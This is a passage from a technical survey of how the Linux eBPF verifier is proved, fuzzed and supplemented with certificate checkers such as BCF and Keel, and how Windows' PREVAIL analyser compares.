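Edamana and colleagues, whose multiplication replaced that one in Linux 6.18, closed this gap with Rocq, the proof system formerly called Coq. Their proof works for every width because it goes through the multiplier bit by bit. Suppose the real running total lies within the verifier's running total. If the next bit is known, both totals change in the same way, and the soundness of addition keeps the real total within the verifier's. If the bit is unknown, the real total either stays the same or grows by the shifted second factor, and the rule's result contains both possibilities. After the last bit, the real total is the product,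 so the verifier's result contains the product.

These proofs apply to the algorithms as written in Rocq. The researchers also proved a C version, which differs from the kernel's code only in passing pointers to tnums, because the proof tool doesn't support passing them by value. The kernel could use the proved version through a thin wrapper, but for now the proof covers the kernel's algorithm and not its source file.

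The new rule, though sound, is not always more precise than the old one. It gives a tighter result for about 70% of all pairs of eight-bit tnums and a looser one for 3.3%.

### Agni: proofs from the kernel's own code

The tool Agni avoids retyping the verifier's rules by starting from the kernel's C code. It checks one operation at a time:

1. The Clang compiler translates the verifier's functions for the operation into LLVM IR, the simple instruction language that the compiler uses internally.
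2. Agni turns the instructions into formulas over 64-bit values. The numbers that the verifier stores for each register are the unknowns.
3. It adds the opposite of the soundness condition: some real inputs fit their descriptions, but the result does not fit the description that the code computed.
4. A solver searches for values that satisfy everything at once. Any solution is a counterexample. If none exists, the code is sound for all inputs.

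The faulty OR rule behind CVE-2020-27194 treated the lower half of a register between 1 and 2^32 + 1 as exactly 1. A solver could return a counterexample in which the register holds 2 and is ORed with 0, which leaves the lower half at 2.

A counterexample can start from register descriptions that no program ever produces. Agni therefore also looks for a short eBPF program that leads to the error from a normal starting state. In 2023, its developers reported that they had checked sixteen kernel versions between 4.14 and 5.19, found previously unknown errors in older versions, and proved that the newest version's range analysis was sound.

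Agni's proof covered only inputs that had already been through the verifier's reduction step, which runs after each operation and makes a register's ranges agree. Without this step, some rules were wrong. For example, suppose two registers are both non-negative as signed numbers, but their unsigned ranges still extend to the largest 64-bit number. The AND rule set the result's signed maximum to its unsigned maximum, which is −1 when read as a signed number. This gave a signed range from 0 to −1, which contains nothing.

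The developers called such rules "latent" unsound operators because the reduction step hid their errors. In 2024, they corrected the rules for AND, OR and XOR so that each is sound by itself. Later changes to the reduction step can no longer expose these errors, and a proof of one rule no longer depends on the code that ran before it.

Agni has since proved the verifier's arithmetic, logic and jump rules sound up to Linux 7.1-rc1, according to Vishwanathan and colleagues.

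### What the branch proof left out

None of this ruled out the invariant violations that broke Cilium. For a conditional jump, Agni proves the following statement, where *R*₁ and *R*₂ describe two registers before the test and *R*₁′ and *R*₂′ describe them afterwards:

If *x*₁ is in *R*₁, *x*₂ is in *R*₂ and the condition holds for *x*₁ and *x*₂, then *x*₁ is in *R*₁′ and *x*₂ is in *R*₂′.

The statement sets no requirement for an impossible branch, where no value meets the condition. It therefore holds even for a rule that produces malformed ranges there, as in the Cilium program, and the solver can't find a counterexample because there is no real value to build one from.

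Vishwanathan and colleagues point out that other proofs of the verifier's rules share this gap, including the one in Bhat and Shacham's *Formal Verification of the Linux Kernel eBPF Verifier Range Analysis* (2022). The assumption that at least one real value fits the input is natural, and it is enough for the safety of accepted programs.

Vishwanathan and colleagues encoded the verifier's operations in Linux 7.1-rc1 as formulas to determine which kinds of register state can follow which. Only a branch that can never be taken can turn a normal state into one that no number fits. If the verifier doesn't detect this contradiction at the branch, later instructions can leave it hidden or turn it into a malformed range, which triggers a warning. They can also turn it back into a state that looks normal, without a warning. The verifier therefore explores dead code more often than the kernel's warnings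 indicate.

The repair came with proofs that `tnum_step` is correct. Given a tnum and a starting number, this function must return the tnum's smallest member greater than that number. The Z3 solver confirmed this for all 64-bit inputs in seconds, and a proof in the Lean theorem prover covers every width. The researchers used a language model, Gemini 4 Argon, to develop the Lean proofs. Using a model matters less here than it might elsewhere because Lean checks every step, but people still have to read the theorem and decide whether it states the right property.

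### Proofs for cnums

In Linux 7.2, cnums replaced the ranges that Agni had checked. Before the change was merged, developers checked four operations with CBMC, a tool that turns C code into formulas much as Agni does. Yu lists the operations as addition, negation, intersection and the test of whether one arc lies inside another.

State pruning needs that last test, but the pruning code still used its own older comparison, so the proof did not prevent the pruning error introduced with cnums.

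### How to recognise a wrong acceptance

Fuzzers can test the parts of the verifier that no proof covers, but a fuzzer needs an oracle, a way to tell whether the code under test has misbehaved. For most kernel code, a crash or a KASAN report is enough. These signals can miss the verifier's worst error, which is to accept an unsafe program. Accepting the program doesn't cause a crash, and even when the program runs, a stray write may land in memory that nobody checks.

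Fuzzers have difficulty generating programs that the verifier accepts. In 48-hour trials described in *BRF*, the general kernel fuzzer Syzkaller got only 19.5% of its programs past the verifier, and those had fewer than five instructions on average. The BRF fuzzer generates C source code instead of bytecode, so the compiler prevents basic mistakes such as jumps to invalid locations. Its developers also reviewed the verifier's error messages, 226 of which concern a program's meaning rather than its format. They added a rule to the generator whenever its programs triggered the same message more than once an hour. With 82 such rules, about 98% of BRF's programs loaded, and it executed eight times as many programs as Syzkaller.

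BRF was built to find vulnerabilities in the runtime, and all four that it found were there. Its generator carefully follows the verifier's rules, which helps it test the runtime but makes it less useful for testing the verifier, because it rarely produces the unsafe programs that a faulty verifier would let through.

Google's Buzzer, from 2023, looks for such programs by testing whether the verifier has computed a wrong range. It generates programs that perform random arithmetic and jumps, add the result to a pointer into a map, and write a known value at that address. If the verifier accepts a program but the value is not in the map afterwards, the program wrote it somewhere else. Buzzer led to the discovery of CVE-2023-2163, the error in the precision marks that made the verifier skip unsafe paths.

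BVF, published in 2024, checks every memory access instead of one chosen write. After the verifier accepts a program, BVF adds a KASAN-style check before the program's loads and stores. A failed check means that the verifier approved a bad access or the kernel gave the program a bad pointer.

One error it exposed was that the verifier treated a possibly null pointer as non-null if it equaled a pointer that needs no null test. But some pointers to kernel objects can be null, and need no test only because the kernel catches failed reads through them. If both pointers were null, they compared equal, and the program could then use the first one without protection.

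These oracles depend on a bad access actually happening. In the same year, Hao Sun and Zhendong Su introduced state embedding, which turns the verifier's own judgement into the test. They first run an accepted program and record the real value of a register. Then they add code that does something forbidden exactly when the register has that value. The program behind CVE-2020-8835, in which r2 really contains 1 while the verifier records 0, would get an ending like this:

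```
if r2 != 1 goto +1
*(u64 *)(r10 + 8) = 0     // outside the stack
r0 = 0
exit
```

A sound verifier must reject the new program, because a real run reaches the forbidden store. The faulty verifier predicts that the jump is always taken, so it never checks the store and accepts the program. This wrong acceptance reveals the error without anyone having to run the unsafe program or find an exploit. In one month the method found 15 previously unknown errors in the verifier, two of which an attacker could use to gain higher privileges.

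State embedding detects an error only if a test run produces a value that the verifier has excluded. It can't find contradictions on dead branches, since no run reaches them. The kernel's warning about malformed ranges can reveal those contradictions, because it appears while the verifier is analysing the program.

### Paying experts to look

The eBPF Foundation has also commissioned a review from the security company STAR Labs. Mulligan's *Strengthening eBPF Security* reports that the reviewers examined the JIT compilers for x86-64 and 64-bit Arm and the assumptions they share with the verifier. The reviewers found no vulnerability in either compiler on its own, or in the one for 64-bit RISC-V.

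The report lists 14 findings, eight rated high-risk, two medium and four low. They include ways to bypass the verifier, leaks of memory and pointers, a race condition that can corrupt memory, and a way to make the verifier unavailable. Developers had fixed two of the low-risk findings at the time of the report, and the others were still going through disclosure.

The review was aimed at the compilers but found bypasses of the verifier instead. Mulligan, who sits on the foundation's board, concludes that eBPF's security depends at least as much on the verifier as on the compilers, and expects the next phase to include deeper analysis of the verifier where appropriate. Outsiders can't yet judge the severity ratings because the technical details of most findings are not public. Even so, eight high-risk findings suggest that years of fuzzing and proofs had not removed the serious errors.

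### Why the proofs don't add up to a verified verifier

The verifier changes faster than people can prove it correct. Bhat and Shacham counted over 14,000 lines in May 2022 and noted that the code changed often, and the verifier has grown considerably since. Agni is easier to keep up to date than a handwritten proof because it can process each new version of the C code. But someone still has to define which numbers a description stands for, and that definition changed with the move to cnums.

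If the proofs ran as part of the kernel's ordinary tests, a developer whose change made a rule unsound would see a failure before the change was merged. Yu names this integration as future work for CBMC.

Such automation is impossible for rules that nobody has written down. The specification of tnum addition fits on one line, but the verifier as a whole has no complete specification, only its code, documentation and tests, so the BRF researchers had to work out the rules from error messages. Proving the pointer rules would require an exact statement of which kernel objects are alive at each hook and for how long. Proofs about helpers and kfuncs would also need a specification for each function, which developers would have to update whenever the function changed.

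Most of the verifier flaws that Chen and colleagues examined by hand, such as wrong pointer types, faulty pruning and false assumptions about helpers, were in parts of the verifier that no proof covers. Some researchers therefore want to do the complicated analysis outside the kernel and prove a much smaller program correct. One such program is Keel, a verified checker for certificates.

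## Getting a safe program accepted

When the verifier rejects a safe program, most developers have to change the program. A certificate can help instead, because it proves a specific fact that the verifier could not derive. Proofs that the verifier is sound don't help with this problem.

Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give a typical example. A tracing program stores two stack traces, the application's and the kernel's, one after the other in an 800-byte map value called `raw_data`:

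```c
usize = bpf_get_stack(ctx, raw_data, 800, ...);
if (usize < 0)
    return 0;
ksize = bpf_get_stack(ctx, raw_data + usize, 800 - usize, ...);
```

The helper writes at most the number of bytes given by its third argument, and returns the number it wrote or a negative error code. After the test, `usize` is between 0 and 800. The second trace starts at byte `usize` and has room for 800 − `usize` bytes, so it can't go past byte 800.

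The verifier keeps separate ranges for the starting offset and the length, each 0 to 800. Adding them gives an end anywhere from 0 to 1,600, so the verifier rejects the program. Further tests on `usize` don't help, because if a test narrows it to between *a* and *b*, the verifier computes a latest end of *b* + (800 − *a*), which exceeds 800 unless *a* and *b* are equal.

### Relations the verifier loses

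Sun (2025), in the patch series *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, collected false rejections from real projects. One comes from Inspektor Gadget, a set of tracing tools:

```
r1 = r8
r1 <<= 32
r1 >>= 32               // r1 = lower half of r8
if r1 > 499 goto out
...
r8 &= 511
r0 += r8                // r0 points to a 501-byte map value
*(u8 *)(r0 + 0) = 1
```

The write can't go beyond byte 499, because the test limits the lower half of r8 and the mask removes the rest. But after the shifts, the verifier no longer treats r1 as a copy of r8, so the test narrows only the range of r1. The verifier puts r8 between 0 and 511 and rejects the write.

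The verifier also rejected a program from Calico, which connects containers over a network. The program sets r3 to zero unless a certain byte is 6, and later reads through r3 only if the same byte is 6. The verifier can't record "not 6" for a byte between 0 and 255, so it also explores the impossible case in which r3 is zero and the byte is 6. Cnums would not help, because the shortest arc that contains 0 to 5 and 7 to 255 also contains 6.

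Such cases are easy to misjudge by hand. In a third example, Sun argues that if subtracting 4 from a byte leaves 2 or more, the byte must be at least 6 and so cannot be 0. But the comparison is unsigned, and 0 − 4 wraps to a very large number, which also passes. The quoted instructions therefore don't rule out the branch that Sun calls unreachable.

### Compilers, budgets and kernel versions

Whether a program loads depends on how it was compiled as well as on its C source. Sun looked for false rejections by compiling the same source with different versions and settings of Clang, because each build gives the verifier different bytecode to check.

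For example, a compiler can replace a choice between 0 and −134 with two instructions that need no jump:

```
w1 s>>= 31      // copies of the sign bit: 0 or −1
w1 &= -134      // 0 or −134
```

All the bits are equal after the shift, but a tnum treats each unknown bit separately. After the mask, the verifier therefore allows many values besides 0 and −134, including −136. If the program then tests for −136, the verifier follows a branch that no run can take. In Sun's example, that branch reads an uninitialised register, so the verifier rejects the program.

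A program can also reach the verifier's limit of one million simulated instructions, even if every access in it is easy to check. Starovoitov explained in a talk why correctly written programs shouldn't reach the limit, as reported in *Taking BPF programs beyond one-million instructions* (Alden, 2025). A programmer may still reach it by accident, because the count depends on how well the verifier prunes paths, which the source code doesn't show.

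Developers who distribute eBPF tools also have to deal with the many different kernels their users run. Kernels from before 2024 will reject a program that relies on the verifier tracking a constant difference between two registers. Newer kernels can also reject programs that older ones accept. The kfunc defaults of January 2026 broke some working programs, and cnums can be less precise than a signed and an unsigned range together. A rejection after a restart can take down a working system, as in the Cilium outage.

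### Changing the program

When the verifier rejects a safe program, the developer first has to find out why. *BPF Verifier Visualizer (bpfvv)* (Solodrai and Rome, 2025) reports that the verifier's log contains a short error message and a trace of the instructions with the register states, and that some logs run to millions of lines. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2026) points out that the message shows where the check stopped, which may be far from where the verifier lost the information it needed. The bpfvv tool displays the program's state at each step, so the developer doesn't have to remember it.

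Linux developers have since redesigned the verifier's error reports. Borkmann, summarizing the changes for Linux 7.3 in the *History log of /linux/kernel/bpf/diagnostics.c*, writes that a report now marks the relevant source lines and instructions and lists the events that led to the failure. This makes rejected programs easier to fix but doesn't make the verifier accept more programs.

A common repair is an extra bounds check. In the Inspektor Gadget program, a test that the masked index is at most 500 would satisfy the verifier. The compiler may delete this test, however, because it can work out that the index never exceeds 499. Programmers can stop it with an empty piece of assembly code:

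```c
i &= 511;
asm volatile("" : "+r"(i));     /* produces no instruction */
if (i > 500)
    return 0;
```

The second line makes the compiler treat `i` as possibly changed, so it must discard any earlier inferences about `i` and keep the test.

Masking avoids the extra branch. If the map value had 512 bytes instead of 501, the existing mask would be enough, though eleven bytes would go unused. But a mask can hide a mistake. If an index of 600 ever occurred, the program would silently write to byte 88 instead of stopping.

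The programmer could enlarge the buffer for the two stack traces to 1,600 bytes, enough for the worst case the verifier considers, but this wastes memory because that case can't occur. The programmer could instead give each trace a fixed 400 bytes, but this cuts off a long trace even when the other is short.

Splitting a program into functions can reduce the number of instructions the verifier has to simulate. It simulates a `static` function again at each call but checks other functions once, on their own. If a `static` function takes 20,000 simulated instructions and is called 60 times, the total is 1.2 million, which is over the limit. Checking the function once, on its own, takes only 20,000. However, this separate check doesn't use what the verifier established about the arguments in the caller, so the function may have to test them again. Programmers can also split the work into several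 programs linked by tail calls. Each program has its own instruction limit, but data has to pass between them through a map or some other shared memory.

Some developers rewrite the C source until the compiler produces bytecode that the verifier accepts, or turn off some compiler optimisations. In *A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible in-kernel verifiers*, Nelson, Wang and Torlak (2021) describe both workarounds as brittle. Either may stop working with the next version of the compiler.

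ePass, a tool described on the eBPF Foundation's website, can make some of the changes automatically. It runs a series of transformations on a rejected program, guided by the verifier's response, and can add run-time checks. The verifier checks the result again before the program loads, so a bad repair might change what the program does but would not bypass the safety check.

It is less clear how much work this takes. Sun describes substantial restructuring and trial and error, especially for failures in deep loops and on long paths. Wu, Feng and colleagues likewise say in *VEP* that developers often have to modify a program repeatedly. Both descriptions come from researchers introducing tools meant to solve the problem, and neither measures developers' time.

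### Proof-carrying code

Many of these rejections would disappear if the verifier tracked relations between registers, as PREVAIL does, but the kernel would have to run a larger and slower analysis. Rex instead relies on a programming language and run-time checks for part of its safety. Proof-carrying code leaves the hard analysis to someone the kernel doesn't have to trust.

George Necula and Peter Lee introduced the idea of requiring a program to come with a proof of its safety in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checks* (1996). The kernel publishes a safety policy and uses the program's machine code to derive a logical formula that holds only if the program obeys the policy. The program's author has to supply a proof of the formula, and the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. The kernel therefore avoids the search for a proof, which can be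 long.

The kernel's check doesn't depend on who wrote the program or the proof. If someone changes the code afterwards, the kernel derives a different formula, and the old proof is normally no longer valid for it. If the proof is still valid, the changed program is also safe.

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters written by hand in assembly language for the DEC Alpha processor. The kernel checked each proof once, which took one to three milliseconds, and then ran the filter without any safety checks. Their filters were faster than those of the Berkeley Packet Filter, which still used an interpreter.

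Nelson, Wang and Torlak returned to the idea for eBPF in 2021, when the verifier had reached about 10,000 lines. Their system, Exoverifier, produced complete safety proofs based on a description of eBPF in Lean. According to Cai and colleagues, the proofs were very large, and the project ended. VEP requires more work from the programmer, who annotates the C source with the facts needed for a proof. A verifier in user space then checks the annotated program, and a small checker confirms the result for the bytecode.

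### BCF: a proof only where the verifier needs one

Most checks don't need a certificate, because the verifier can already settle them. Sun's eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), from 2025, keeps the existing verifier and requests a proof only when a check would otherwise fail:

1. The verifier goes back from the failed check to find the instructions that produced the values involved.
2. It goes through these instructions again and records each calculation as a formula instead of approximating it with a range.
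3. It combines the conditions for reaching the check with the statement that the check fails, and returns the resulting formula to the loader. A file descriptor preserves the half-finished verification.
4. The loader passes the formula to cvc5, an SMT solver. If no values can satisfy the formula, the solver produces a proof of this.
5. The loader submits the proof. The kernel checks it, corrects the verifier's state and continues.

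For the stack traces, let *u* stand for `usize`. Leaving out some conversions between 32 and 64 bits, the formula is:

0 ≤ *u* ≤ 800 and *u* + (800 − *u*) > 800

The verifier now has a single *u* in both places, so it keeps the relation between offset and length. The proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Twenty steps handle the conversions and show that the second trace starts at byte *u*. Others reduce *u* + (800 − *u*) to 800. The formula then becomes 800 > 800, which is the contradiction the kernel checks for.

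BCF can also prove that a branch is impossible. In the example with −134 and −136, the formula requires a value to be negative, equal to −136, and either 0 or −134. This proof is longer, with 715 steps and 17,244 bytes.

Sun reports that BCF made 403 of 512 previously rejected programs (79%) loadable. Proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes. The kernel checked the largest in about three seconds, but such large proofs are rare. Cai and colleagues found that 98.6% of the certificates the kernel received took about 12 to 13 microseconds each to check.

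When Starovoitov replied to the patches in November 2025, he asked how the number 512 related to the roughly 1,500 object files in Sun's public collection, many of which seemed to fail for similar reasons. He also asked which specific gaps in the verifier the files revealed beyond three that Sun had already described. If a few gaps account for most of the failures, kernel developers might be able to close them without adding a proof system.

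Sun replied that the collection holds 1,588 files, many of them different builds of the same source, and that the 512 were those for which the verifier had processed different numbers of instructions or states. Two builds of one program can therefore both be among the 512. The result shows that BCF can handle most of the rejections in this collection, but it doesn't show what share of developers' rejections BCF would prevent in practice. Sun also maintained that the further examples would be hard to fix with small improvements to the verifier.

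### Making the proofs in advance

With BCF, the machine that loads the program needs access to a solver, and loading stops while the solver runs. Proof-Carrying BPF, which Cai and Nagarakatte presented in 2026, moves this work to compile time. The compiler runs a copy of the kernel's verifier, finds the checks that will fail, uses the solver to prove them, and stores the certificates in the object file.

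The target machine then needs no solver. But the copy has to predict exactly which formulas the kernel will need proved, and a different kernel version might fail at another instruction or build another formula. A certificate for the wrong formula would keep the program from loading, but it would not endanger the kernel, because the checker compares the certificate's formula with the kernel's own. BCF avoids this problem by waiting for the kernel to supply the formula.

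### Does this add trust?

In both systems, the kernel does not have to trust the solver, because a faulty solver can only produce a proof that the kernel rejects. Sun puts solvers of this kind at more than 500,000 lines of code. The kernel does have to trust a proof checker of about 5,000 lines and the code added to the verifier to build the formulas, and an error in either can let an unsafe program through. Supporters of the two systems are therefore only partly right that the kernel can accept more programs without trusting more code.

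Sun expected the checker to be much easier to maintain than the verifier, because its fifty rules are independent and a developer can understand each one separately. But one wrong rule could still make the checker accept a proof of any formula, because a single false statement can be enough to derive a contradiction, and the checker accepts any proof that ends in one.

Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in BCF's checker while writing an exact specification of it:

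| Kind of bug | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Steps accepted without a check | 1 | the checker accepts any equation that the user supplies |
| Wrong proof rules | 6 | a rule ignores that a product can wrap around |
| Missing checks | 4 | the checker reads through a null pointer |
| Other memory errors | 2 | the checker writes past the end of an array |

When the researchers repeated BCF's evaluation, 7.2% of the steps the kernel processed were unchecked. The proof about the 800-byte buffer also contains an unchecked step. These proofs came from a solver that worked correctly, so their conclusions were still right and ordinary tests would not have revealed the error.

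One of the wrong rules simplifies *y* · *a* < *x* · *a* to *y* < *x*. The two are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic if *a* is positive, but not always in fixed-width arithmetic, where products can overflow. For example, with signed 8-bit numbers *y* = 64, *x* = 0 and *a* = 2, the product *y* · *a* wraps round to −128. This is less than *x* · *a*, which is 0, so the first comparison is true although *y* < *x* is false.

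The researchers used this false equation to build a 13-step certificate that reaches a contradiction without using the kernel's formula. BCF's checker therefore accepts the certificate for any formula. They also tried forged certificates on a running kernel with BCF's patches, and the kernel accepted them.

An attacker with such a certificate could get past a bounds check that the verifier had rightly rejected. The danger was limited because Sun's patches enable BCF only for privileged users.

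### Keel's three guarantees

Cai and colleagues replaced BCF's checker with their own, Keel, which reads the same certificates. They first wrote a checker in Lean as a mathematical function, then a C version for the kernel, and proved that the C version accepts a certificate only if the Lean function does. Keel guarantees the following for every possible certificate, including a maliciously malformed one:

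- **Soundness.** If Keel accepts a certificate, no values satisfy the kernel's formula. The proof shows that each rule derives only statements that follow from the formula. If a contradiction follows, the formula can never be true.
- **Memory safety.** The C code never reads or writes outside its memory, never does anything that the C standard leaves undefined, and frees all the memory it allocates, even if the kernel runs out of memory halfway.
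- **Limited time and memory.** Both grow at most in proportion to the size of the input. Keel starts with two budgets, subtracts from them before each piece of work that depends on the input, and rejects the certificate if either would run out.

The rule about products now requires the multiplication of a *w*-bit factor and a *w′*-bit factor to use at least *w* + *w′* bits, so that the product cannot wrap around. Two 8-bit factors therefore need 16 bits, so Keel rejects the forged certificate.

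Keel stores this rule and 163 other rewriting rules in a table, separate from the code that applies them. A developer who adds a rule has to prove only that rule. The researchers tried this with 13 rules and did not have to change any C function. The entries and proofs for these rules had a median length of 35 lines.

The proofs are about ten times as long as the C program, which has about 6,600 lines. The proof that the program matches the Lean function has 52,398 lines, and the proof of the time and memory limits has 12,863. The researchers developed the proofs with two AI tools, Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon, and Lean checked every step.

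Keel is also faster than BCF's checker, which took 1.3 times as long in total when both ran in the kernel. For the slowest 1.4% of certificates, Keel's median time was 55 microseconds, compared with 110 for BCF's checker. Keel stores each expression only once, so it can compare two expressions by comparing their positions in an array, whereas BCF's checker compares them part by part. Keel uses slightly more memory, with a median peak of 13 kilobytes compared with 10.

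Keel and BCF's checker accepted the same 1,226 of the 1,588 object files in Sun's collection and rejected the other 362, so the missing checks did not cause BCF's acceptance results. Keel also accepted 16 valid certificates that BCF's checker had rejected. The researchers ran 64 million randomly altered certificates through Keel without a crash or a memory leak.

### What Keel still trusts

Keel proves that the answer to a formula is right, but not that the formula is the right one to check. The verifier still builds the formula, and no proof covers the code that does this. In the 800-byte example, the formula assumes that `bpf_get_stack` returns at most 800. If the helper could return more, the proof would still be valid, but the second trace could start beyond the end of the buffer. Such false assumptions do occur, as in the helper declaration errors behind CVE-2026-45903.

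Keel's guarantees also depend on the researchers' definitions of 64-bit arithmetic and the C language, their description of the seven kernel functions that Keel calls, the C compiler, and a 268-line program that prints the C code from Lean. The researchers partly checked their definition of C by proving that it agrees with CompCert's. Keel covers only the checks that the verifier passes to it. If the verifier wrongly treats a check as settled, it never requests a certificate.

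A group at the Technical University of Munich wants certificates to replace much more of the verifier. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) proposes certificates that describe what holds at every point of a program, including a fact about each loop that remains true from one iteration to the next. The kernel would check that this fact is true at the start, that one iteration preserves it, and that it guarantees that every access in the loop is safe. The kernel would then not have to simulate the loop repeatedly. The prototype handles only some eBPF programs, and the group still has to decide how to state the rules for helpers and kfuncs, which change with the kernel.

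### What has reached mainline Linux

BCF, Proof-Carrying BPF and Keel do not appear to have entered mainline Linux. Sun submitted BCF in November 2025 as a request for comments, and Starovoitov began his reply with "This is not a review yet." To test Keel, Cai and colleagues had to apply BCF's patches to Linux 6.19-rc1 themselves. That kernel is older than cnums, so the code that connects BCF to the verifier would probably need changes for Linux 7.2.

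Kernel developers have been more willing to adopt proofs about the verifier than proofs supplied with programs. For example, Cai and colleagues report that Agni now runs in the verifier's automatic tests. A developer whose safe program fails to load on an ordinary kernel still has to change the program or how it is compiled.

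## Using a different analyser: PREVAIL and eBPF for Windows

Windows also runs eBPF programs, but checks them with a separately designed analyser called PREVAIL. *Simple and Precise Static Analysis of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions* (Gershuni, Amit and colleagues, 2019) introduced PREVAIL to address three problems with the Linux verifier of the time: it rejected too many safe programs, struggled with programs that had many paths, and allowed no loops. PREVAIL reads the same bytecode, but merges paths where they meet and tracks how variables relate to each other. Linux developers can use it to study a program but not to get it loaded, because the kernel relies only on its own verifier.

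### Joining paths

Where two branches meet, the Linux verifier checks the rest of the program separately for each, unless pruning applies. PREVAIL joins the two states, which means it combines them into one that covers both, and continues from there. For ranges, a join takes the smaller minimum and the larger maximum, so joining 0 to 13 with 5 to 15 gives 0 to 15.

The earlier program that builds a number in r3 bit by bit and then reads a byte at that offset exceeds the Linux verifier's budget when it has eighteen groups of instructions. PREVAIL joins the states after each group, so the range of r3 grows from 0–1 to 0–3, then 0–7, and finally 0–262,143. PREVAIL can therefore prove the read safe in a map value of 262,144 bytes after going through the program's 57 instructions once.

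### Tracking differences between variables

PREVAIL describes numbers with the zone domain. A zone constraint, *X* − *Y* ≤ *C*, limits how far one variable can exceed another, where *C* is a fixed number. Setting *Y* to zero gives an upper limit on *X*, and setting *X* to zero gives a lower limit on *Y*.

PREVAIL stores a pointer as a memory region and an offset into it. In `count_ports`, `data` has offset 0 in the packet. Let *E* be the unknown offset of `end`, and *t* the offset of `tcp`, which is 14 + `len`. If the program continues after the test `if (tcp + 4 > end)`, then *t* + 4 ≤ *E*. As a zone constraint, this is

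*t* − *E* ≤ −4.

Reading `tcp[3]` accesses the byte at offset *t* + 3, so it is safe if *t* + 4 ≤ *E*, which is the same constraint. The offset also can't be negative, because `len` is at least 0.

Zone constraints can be combined. The Linux verifier would reject a version of `count_ports` that tested only once, at the start, for 78 bytes. With zone constraints, the proof takes one addition:

```
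0 − E ≤ −78      the packet has at least 78 bytes
t − 0 ≤  74      the largest offset is 14 + 60
t − E ≤  −4      the sum of both lines
```

Combining constraints in this way takes time that grows with the cube of the number of variables in the worst case. Gershuni and colleagues found that, in practice, the running time grew roughly in proportion to program length.

They chose this domain after comparing several on 111 real programs. On the full set of 192 that they later used, the results were:

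| Domain | What it can express | Programs it failed to prove safe |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | limits on one variable | 64 |
| Zone | also limits on *x* − *y* | 1 |
| Octagon | also limits on *x* + *y* | 1 |
| Polyhedra | limits on any weighted sum of variables | at least 21 |

Polyhedra should be the most precise, but the library used for it stored the weights as 64-bit integers and failed when a weight didn't fit. Octagon was slower than Zone and proved no more programs safe.

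Zone still can't express some useful relations, such as a limit on the sum of two variables. The program that stores two stack traces in 800 bytes is safe because the second trace's starting offset and length add up to at most 800. Octagon can express this limit.

### Loops without counting rounds

For a loop, PREVAIL looks for a fixed point, a description of the state that another round doesn't change. One example is the loop that adds 1 to r1, starting from 0, for as long as r1 is below K. At the top of the loop, r1 is first 0, and after one round the join gives 0 to 1. The upper limit would keep growing by one each round, so PREVAIL drops it and tries "r1 is at least 0". Another round doesn't change this description, so it is a fixed point. The program jumps back only if r1 is below K, so PREVAIL can then tighten the description to "r1 is between 0 and K − 1".

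Dropping the limit is called widening, and tightening the result is called narrowing. They take the same few passes however large K is, whereas the Linux verifier simulates every iteration of such a loop.

A fixed point doesn't show that a loop ends, and the 2019 version had no termination check. *PREVAIL understanding the Windows eBPF verifier* (2023) reports that the developers added one in 2021 that limits a run to 100,000 instructions. The example loop has three instructions per round, so it could run for at most about 33,000 rounds, a tenth of what Linux allows. The developers could raise this limit without making the analysis slower.

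### What joins lose

A join can discard the information that makes a program safe. Suppose a program passes an offset and a length to a helper that writes into a 64-byte buffer:

```
if flag:   offset = 0,    length = 60
else:      offset = 60,   length = 4
```

The Linux verifier checks each path separately and finds that neither write goes past byte 64. PREVAIL joins the two paths, which gives an offset of 0 to 60 and a length of 4 to 60. With those ranges the write could end at byte 120, so PREVAIL rejects the program. The programmer could avoid this by calling the helper separately in each branch.

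Joins once affected register types in a similar way. PREVAIL numbered the types and tracked them in the zone domain, which can't represent a range with gaps, so joining two types also added every type numbered between them, according to a commit message. In February 2026, the developers switched to sets of types. Joins still lose some precision. One test program with a loop used to make PREVAIL hang. PREVAIL now finishes quickly but rejects the program because the join at the loop loses type information.

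### The 2019 evaluation

The 192 programs came from the Linux source tree, a related collection of examples, the network switch Open vSwitch, the intrusion-detection system Suricata, and Cilium. Gershuni and colleagues excluded programs with features that PREVAIL did not yet support, such as helpers that move the packet. They had used 111 of the 192 programs while developing PREVAIL, and the one program it failed to prove safe was among the other 81.

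PREVAIL needed at most 5.2 seconds per program and processed about 1,500 instructions per second. The Linux verifier was faster on every program. *PREVAIL understanding the Windows eBPF verifier* reports that PREVAIL used around 1.5 gigabytes of memory on the largest programs, while the Linux verifier needed at most about a second and a few megabytes.

Gershuni and colleagues considered this memory use unacceptable inside a kernel. They planned to let an untrusted process find the fixed point and have the kernel make only the last pass to confirm it. The Munich group's proposed certificates, which include a fact about each loop, follow a similar idea.

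The comparison favoured Linux because developers had already adapted these programs to its verifier. Gershuni and colleagues therefore searched the projects' histories for safe programs that Linux had rejected. They found nine that developers had changed because of the verifier's low precision, and PREVAIL accepted all nine originals. In one case, the Linux verifier handled the test `data + X > data_end` but not `data + X <= data_end`. PREVAIL also accepted six programs that had been too complex for the Linux verifier.

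In an artificial program that compares two pairs of strings, each comparison can stop at any character, so the number of paths grows with the square of the string length. The Linux verifier reached its limit on this program at 69 characters, while PREVAIL's running time grew in proportion to the length.

### How both analysers have changed

Linux has since gained loops and become faster. In January 2025, Derri, Lawall and Lazri (2025), in *Performance evaluation of the Linux kernel eBPF verifier*, repeated the comparison with 144 of the 192 programs, leaving out those whose type ordinary loaders couldn't determine:

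| Analyser | 2019 comparison versions | 2025 comparison versions |
|---|---|---|
| Linux verifier | 143 (Linux 4.19) | 144 (Linux 6.10) |
| PREVAIL | 143 | 140 |

The newer PREVAIL used less memory than the 2019 version but rejected four programs that the older one had accepted. Derri and colleagues suspected a regression that needed further investigation. PREVAIL was still faster on the string comparison when the compiler left its loops in place.

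A year later, the *Prevail v0.2.0* release notes (vbpf, February 2026) reported that PREVAIL had become more than four times faster on large programs. It now describes over 200 Linux helpers and supports kfuncs. It checks that a function passed to a helper such as `bpf_for_each_map_elem` exists, but does not yet check the function's body.

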